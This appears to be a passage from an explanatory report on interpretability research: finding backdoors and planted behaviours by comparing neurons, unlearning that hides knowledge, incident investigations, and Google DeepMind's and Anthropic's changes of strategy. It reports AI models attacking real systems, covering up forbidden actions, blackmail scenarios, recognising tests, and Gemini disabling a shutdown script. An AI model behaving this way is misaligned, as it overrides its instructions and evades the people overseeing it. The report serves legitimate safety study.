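Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. The planted behaviours they studied were backdoors set off by a particular trigger, emergent misalignment, and preferences learned from seemingly unrelated data such as lists of numbers. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, even from the weights alone. Finetuning had mostly reused functions that the neurons already had, much as the bad advice strengthened a persona that GPT-4o already represented.

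An auditor needs access to both versions of the model to use this method. Narrowly finetuned models may also be unusually easy cases, because one small set of examples causes almost all of the change. Ordinary training changes a model in thousands of ways at once, so the important neurons could be much harder to pick out.

Shone and Dunlap's last case was unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, here about cyberattacks. The usual test is to ask the model questions and see whether its accuracy has fallen, but accuracy also falls if the model still has the knowledge and fails to use it. Shone and Dunlap used the neurons to help distinguish the two cases, and most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some appeared to work like a backdoor. A developer who relied only on the questions could release the model's weights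 believing the knowledge was gone.

### Investigating incidents

By 2026, Anthropic was also using interpretability to investigate things its models had already done. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) mentions cases of Claude and other companies' models attacking real people's computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. His team helped look for the causes of several incidents, including one during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Alignment* page also lists a report from October 9, 2026, on unintended actions the company observed in its evaluations and its own use of Claude.

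A log records which commands a model ran, but the same commands can have different explanations. A model that breaks into a real company's server may have thought the server was part of an exercise, or may have recognised that it was real and carried on. The two cases need different remedies. Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its situation influenced the decision.

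A model's written reasoning is the simplest source of evidence, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators have to rely more on a model's activations when it writes down less of its reasoning.

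If investigators have the model and a full record of the incident, they can run the same text through the model again and see which features become active. But an active feature is weak evidence of a motive. Only one of the desperation features that Anthropic tested in its blackmail scenario led to blackmail, and someone who had read only the features' labels could have blamed any of them.

Suppressing a feature and repeating the run gives better evidence, because investigators can see whether the action changes. In the case of the deleted files, the model had refused to delete them, but it did so when the direction representing being tested was suppressed. This showed only that the direction could affect the decision, since the intervention might also have damaged the model's reasoning. Investigators can strengthen their case by changing the situation, for instance by adding clear signs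 that a server belongs to a real company, and checking whether the features and the behaviour change together. Changing the situation needs no interpretability, and a reading of the activations would be hard to trust without it.

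## How the field's pace is judged

Companies now want explanations of their models' behaviour soon after an incident, which raises the question of whether interpretability is advancing fast enough. No experiment can settle this, so the evidence comes from head counts, forecasts, lists of unsolved problems and changes of plan at leading laboratories. This is weaker than evidence from a blind audit or an ablation, because it reflects what researchers believe and where they put their effort, and a whole field can misjudge its own prospects.

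### From one team to hundreds of researchers

Six people at OpenAI wrote *Zoom In* and published it in *Distill*, an online journal for interactive articles about machine learning. Amodei describes Olah as one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding the insides of neural networks, at Google and then at OpenAI. When the two left to start Anthropic with others, they made interpretability central to the company and turned from image models to language models.

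In 2025, almost five years after *Zoom In*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues surveyed the field's unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The paper has more than two dozen authors from at least 15 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and the research group EleutherAI. One author came from MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to AI safety research. Such programmes also produce results, such as Jasmine Shone's work on neurons through Anthropic's fellows programme.

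Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, said the field had grown from "a handful" of researchers five years earlier to hundreds. This is an interviewer's rough estimate, good enough to show that the field grew many times over but not to calculate a growth rate.

The research has since attracted commercial interest. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups. In late 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A buyer's interest shows that it expects the research to be valuable, but is not evidence that Cammarata is right about neurons.

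A field with more researchers can check more of its results. Researchers outside the largest laboratories ran several of the controls that exposed weak explanations, such as training autoencoders on random networks or with different starting weights. But a large field can also put much of its effort into one method before anyone knows how well it works. Google DeepMind's team came to think this had happened with sparse autoencoders.

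### What counts as "mechanistic"

A head count of researchers depends on how the field is defined. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, research must make a causal claim. Ablating the units that detect ski resorts would qualify. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals, including training a probe, which the narrow sense excludes. The narrow cultural sense refers to a particular movement, and the broad cultural sense to the entire field of interpretability.

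Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a divide between two communities. Researchers in natural language processing already had a tradition of interpreting language models when the "mechanistic" community formed separately and began working in parallel. The older community later adopted the label.

Who uses the label "mechanistic" affects how fast the field appears to have grown. Suppose 100 people belong to the newer movement and 300 others study the insides of language models under another name. If the 300 adopt the label, the number of "mechanistic" researchers quadruples although nobody has changed what they do. Counting only "a handful" of researchers in 2020 has the same problem, since it probably leaves out groups such as Bau's, which was already ablating and steering individual units.

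Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it produces. The explanation has to concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, give the causal steps, and make falsifiable predictions. This definition applies regardless of who did the work or where they published it, but it would exclude much of what interpretability teams now do, including steering a model with a direction that nobody fully understands.

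### Olah's five hurdles

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important problem. After progress with sparse autoencoders, he listed five further hurdles to a mechanistic understanding of neural networks. By December 2026, researchers had made some progress on each hurdle but had not overcome any.

| Hurdle | The difficulty | Progress by December 2026 |
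|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Autoencoders find only some of a model's features | Larger lists still miss rare concepts and leave reconstruction errors |
| Cross-layer superposition | Several layers can share the work of representing one feature | Cross-layer transcoders merge the pieces, but can hide how the model builds the feature up |
| Attention superposition | Several attention heads can share one function | Anthropic added explanations of attention patterns to its graphs in 2025 |
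| Interference weights | Overlapping directions create connections between unrelated features | Olah and colleagues studied the problem in a toy model in 2025 |
| Zooming out | Millions of small parts do not add up to an overall picture | The J-space describes some kinds of reasoning at a higher level |

Olah was optimistic about the problems on the list. Researchers had explored them relatively little, so he thought there might be easy gains. Researchers could also work on several of them at once, whereas superposition had often made it hard to study the problems that came after it.

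He was less sure about the rarest features, which he compared to dark matter. Anthropic's largest autoencoder had found about 13 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also knew about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about where streets crossed. Olah assumed at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features:

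13 million × 100 = 1.3 billion

Amodei later gave a similar figure, writing that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Both estimates come from the same company and rest on little direct measurement, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Olah thought that some features might remain impossible to extract without a far more efficient method.

A dated list of specific problems is a better guide to pace than a general statement of hope, because anyone can return to it later and see what has changed. But the list depends on a particular research approach. Olah expected researchers to extract features first and then study the connections between them. If Cammarata is right that a network's own neurons are mostly readable, some of the listed problems are specific to that approach, and researchers could avoid them by using a different one.

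Sharkey and colleagues produced a much longer list in January 2025. It covers weaknesses in the methods, the difficulty of using them for particular goals, and social questions the research raises. Because many institutions contributed to it, the paper is better evidence of what the field considered unsolved than one person's list would be. It does not show how quickly people are solving these problems, and progress may well reveal new ones.

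Some of the people who signed it have since changed their priorities. Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind announced their team's new strategy 11 months later, and Jack Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic a year after that.

### Amodei's race

In April 2025, Amodei described success as a check-up for AI models, comparable to an MRI scan, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. These included tendencies to lie or seek power, and flaws that let users get around a model's safety training. Developers would scan a model, train it further to address any problems, and scan it again. He thought such tests would probably become a key part of how Anthropic released its most capable models.

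In "The Urgency of Interpretability" (2025), Dario Amodei bet that within 5–10 years, or by 2030 to 2035, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI, much like an MRI. He also described a separate Anthropic goal, that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal is less demanding than a full MRI, so missing it would be a setback for the bet. It would not refute the bet, because companies often set goals that they do not expect to meet.

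Amodei feared that even this might be too late. He expected that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems worked. He called for more researchers and for laws requiring companies to disclose how they test their models. He opposed making the scans themselves compulsory, because the method was still too new for a law to specify what companies should do. He also argued that controls on exporting chips to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could use for interpretability.

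Recent results gave him some reason for optimism. He wrote that a year earlier, nobody could trace a network's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it. But two breakthroughs in a year are limited evidence for predicting a decade of progress.

Amodei also had a stake in the matter, because his company led much of the research and planned to use it to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers want explanations for decisions. Google DeepMind had lowered the priority of its research on autoencoders a month before the essay appeared, so well-informed people were drawing opposite conclusions from the same period.

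### Where the 2027 aim stands

"By 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year. In either case, it is hard to say what would count as success, because nobody knows how many problems a real model has. The quantity to measure is

share detected = problems found / all problems

When researchers plant the problems themselves, as Marks and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they know how many there are to find. For an ordinary model, they could estimate the total by comparing two methods. Suppose they find 12 problems with interpretability and 10 with ordinary testing, and 3 are on both lists. Interpretability has then found 30% of the problems that testing found. If the methods are independent and interpretability has found the same share of all problems, the total is about 12 / 0.3 = 40, and interpretability has missed about 28.

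However, the two methods are unlikely to be fully independent, because a problem that is hard to find with one may also be hard to find with the other. The estimated total number of problems would then be too low, and the share detected would look higher than it was. The estimate is least reliable in the case that people worry about most, when a model deliberately hides a problem from its testers.

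By December 2026 the evidence fell well short of the goal. The tools had found some problems in some models, but nobody had shown that they could reliably find most. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped auditors discover planted behaviours in finetuned models, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Lindsey still says his team urgently needs to develop, test and deploy better monitoring of activations. Much of the team's recent work is useful for explaining misbehaviour that people have already noticed, but doesn't detect it.

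Events have matched Amodei's fear more closely than the goal. By late 2026, AI models had attacked real people's computer systems, and developers were still working out how to predict such behaviour.

### Google DeepMind's change of plan

In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues wrote in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of future AI, and would measure its progress with "proxy tasks", which are tests on current models that stand in for a later goal. Examples include discovering an objective that someone else has hidden in a model and preventing emergent misalignment without changing the training data.

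They said they had been disappointed by progress on ambitious work, both their own and other people's. Dictionary learning methods, such as sparse autoencoders, still left large errors that showed no sign of going away. Models also compensated when researchers switched off a part, which made ablation results hard to interpret. Some groups had designed networks to be readable from the start, but nothing suggested that the techniques would become efficient enough for leading models.

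Models had meanwhile become harder to explain in full. An attribution graph covers a model's choice of one token. An agent that works for hours may write tens of thousands of tokens, each depending on earlier choices, some of them random, and on what its tools returned. Even with a perfect graph for each token, someone would still have to combine tens of thousands of graphs.

The team also criticized how it had measured its own progress. It had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, mainly trying to reduce their reconstruction error for a given number of active features. Nobody could say how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful, or what a small improvement would let people do. The team felt that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activation readable. It learned far more by trying them on practical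 tasks, where the results were mostly poor.

Other reasons were more hopeful. Models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in how developers reward them. In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests without fully understanding it. The team took this as proof that partial understanding could be enough. It also noted that a direction computed from one pair of prompts had worked better than autoencoder features.

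The new approach starts with the simplest method that might work. In one of the team's own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without examining its activations, and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that the shutdown came first, it always complied.

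Nanda and colleagues described ambitious work as one bet among several and wrote that they could not rule out its success. Some of them wanted more curiosity-driven research than others did. Their advice was for the next person to enter the field, who they thought would probably achieve more by working on a concrete task with a current model. They stated that they wanted results within about ten years and took seriously the possibility that human-level AI was only two to five years away. Someone who expects human-level AI to take much longer has less reason to follow their advice.

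### Anthropic's change of plan

Lindsey published Anthropic's update on December 3, 2026. The team had historically focused on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun basic research that describes how models think at different levels of abstraction, instead of always starting from the smallest parts.

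Lindsey first cites the demands of current safety work. Models had misbehaved in ways that needed explaining, both inside the company and in public, and they were writing down less of their reasoning. Training a model to behave well often works only in situations similar to the training, which gives developers a reason to study what the model has learned.

Anthropic now presents its interpretability research in similar terms, as a way to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning in real models. Lindsey still lists basic science among the company's priorities.

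The two laboratories also differ in how they work. Google DeepMind's researchers explore an idea for about two weeks before asking whether they are making progress, and they want a proxy task to check it against. By their account, Lindsey's team starts with an interesting behaviour and tries many tools until it understands what is happening. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful as a final check, but not especially helpful along the way.

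### Disappointment or urgency

The teams may have made these changes because full reverse-engineering did not work, or because safety problems became too pressing to wait for it. A change of plan is stronger evidence than an opinion, since the team gives up years of effort. But either reason could have led to the same decision, and the teams' own explanations are the main evidence of which one did.

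Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of autoencoders, its main tool, in March 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests gave the team a leading example of urgent applied work only months later, so disappointment with the tool came first. Nanda had also told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. He had helped make that goal attractive by leading the study of addition modulo 113, one of the most complete explanations of any network. His concession that the goal had failed is therefore more credible than the same words from a lifelong sceptic, though it is still one person's judgement.

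The case that urgency drove the shift to nearer goals is stronger for Anthropic, which made the shift during a year when it had to investigate real incidents. Lindsey's main reasons would hold even if the ambitious programme were going well, because a company cannot wait until the science is complete to investigate an incident. Still, a team that believed it was close to full understanding would have had a strong reason to finish the job, because full understanding would help with every later incident. The shift therefore suggests that the team did not expect to get there soon.

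Both readings are therefore partly true, to different degrees at the two companies. Neither change shows that full understanding is impossible. Both teams work for companies that release new models every few months, and such companies probably value results within 18 months more than a university would.

### The case against the approach

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has doubted mechanistic interpretability for years. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) blame its failures on the flawed founding assumption that people can usefully reduce a model's behaviour to a set of small mechanisms. They see AI models as complex systems and would rather study them from the top down, beginning with large-scale patterns in what a model represents.

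The objection is serious because large models contain so many parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, roughly as much as 140,000 long books at a megabyte each. Much of that may be redundant, but an explanation short enough for one person to read would still have to leave out nearly everything.

How much the objection matters depends on what the explanation is for. Finding out why a model answered "Austin" doesn't require all 140,000 books. In the experiment that replaced Texas with California, a very short account was enough to make a correct prediction. This is also evidence against the article's strongest claim, that years of work had failed to provide any insight into AI behaviour. The objection is stronger when the goal is to certify that a model is safe, because an explanation that omits most of the model might omit the dangerous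 part.

Top-down methods can complement autoencoders as well as compete with them. Persona vectors and the directions that Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 both start from a large-scale property. Interpretability teams have widely adopted them, which supports the critics on this point. But it took an autoencoder to find Sonnet 4.5's feature for fake or suspicious content, because nobody had thought to look for it.

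In the newsletter version of the article, Hendrycks and Hiscott also overstate a change of plan at Google DeepMind. They write that it was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability. The version on the AI Frontiers website is limited to sparse autoencoders, which matches what the team had announced. The broader claim, if true, would have been much stronger evidence against the field.

When the broader change came, a sceptical commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called the outcome entirely foreseeable. The commenter had left interpretability out of a list of AI safety research problems in 2021, and deserves some credit for the early prediction. So far it has been right about the most ambitious goal, but abandoning the field would have been a mistake, since it produced the tools that auditors now use.

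### Defenders of ambitious research

Another commenter objected to choosing research by its expected usefulness, arguing that scientists who ask what is useful now will miss the discoveries that matter most. The commenter said Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to prove useful within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risks from AI.

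The comparison with Newton and Darwin suffers from selection bias, because people remember the curious scientists who succeeded and forget the rest. But it does identify a real problem: if every team needs results within 18 months, nobody will do the work that takes ten years, even if no other work could succeed. Nanda and colleagues accept this and want part of the field to keep doing such research, but they think curiosity-driven work is already over-represented because researchers enjoy it.

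Other critics argue that the pragmatic method cannot deliver what it promises. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* finds a gap in the method's use of proxy tasks. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model openly admits to lying could do very well on a test but fail against real deception. Google DeepMind's team also gives this example and recommends that researchers look for flaws in their own tests. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* questions who should do this, when and how, since a team could work on a faulty test for months without noticing.

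*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability takes extra work, yet on practical tasks it competes with simpler methods that don't. The research that survives is whatever beats those methods, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The paper considers Anthropic's written descriptions of activations a failure by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence and because the descriptions can contain made-up details.

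The warning about incentives is fair, but the two standards can support each other. Tigges and colleagues tested understanding by replacing a neuron's activations with predicted values, which also produced a score that others can try to beat. Google DeepMind's researchers make the same point when they count a correct prediction about a model's behaviour as a proxy task.

Cammarata defends the old ambition most directly. He writes that the outlook may be far better than he had feared, and he wants researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits at high speed, with AI agents running the experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the ambition on philosophical grounds, arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. If they are right, progress depends mainly on effort and technique, whereas on Hendrycks and Hiscott's view of complex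 systems, more effort would run into the same limits.

Replacing many neurons at once with values predicted from their descriptions would help test which side is right. If the model kept most of its abilities, the critics would have to explain why. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the descriptions might just need more work.

### Keeping up with the models

The number of discoveries is an unreliable measure of progress, since it can rise while researchers fall behind. Anthropic's longest list of features grew about 260-fold between October 2023 and May 2024, to 34 million. Ten months later, the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had slightly fewer. This doesn't show that progress stopped, because Anthropic's researchers had turned to the connections between features, which the count doesn't include.

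A fairer measure would be the share of a model that researchers can explain. Olah roughly estimated that 13 million known features were about 1% of the total. If researchers could find three times as many two years later, but the newest model had five times as many to find, the known share would fall to 0.6%. Researchers would have made real progress but would understand a smaller part of the model people were using.

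Nobody has reliable values for these quantities, but there are signs that the task grows with model size. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Neurons in bigger models may also be easier to describe individually, as Cammarata found in image networks, so there would be more steps but each would be easier.

More capable models also speed up interpretability research, so the two sides of Amodei's race between interpretability and AI capability are not fully separate. GPT-4 was writing labels for GPT-2's neurons in 2023, and by 2026 AI agents were running their own experiments on neurons. Whether this help is enough for interpretability to keep up is unknown, and depends on whether people can trust one AI system's explanation of another.

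The amount of reasoning that models leave unwritten changes the comparison again. A model that writes out its reasoning gives investigators evidence that they can simply read. Suppose reading it reveals a share w of a model's problems, and tools for examining activations catch a share i of the rest. Together they find

total = w + (1 − w) × i

Suppose developers find a share w of a model's problems by reading what it writes down, and interpretability tools find a share i of the rest. If w is 0.8 and i is 0.1, developers find 0.82 of the problems in total. If a newer model writes down less, w might fall to 0.5. Even if better tools quadruple i to 0.4, the total drops to 0.70, so developers miss more problems than before. To keep the total at 0.82, i would have to rise to 0.64.

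The figures are invented, but Lindsey reports that models are doing more of their reasoning internally, so w is probably falling. Training can accidentally lower it further, for instance by rewarding reasoning that looks good to the people reading it. Google DeepMind's investigation of the shutdown script took little effort because Gemini had written down what confused it. If a later model disabled the script without writing down why, the researchers could still change its instructions and watch what it did. But to find out what it had been thinking, they would need the kind of tool they hadn't needed with Gemini.
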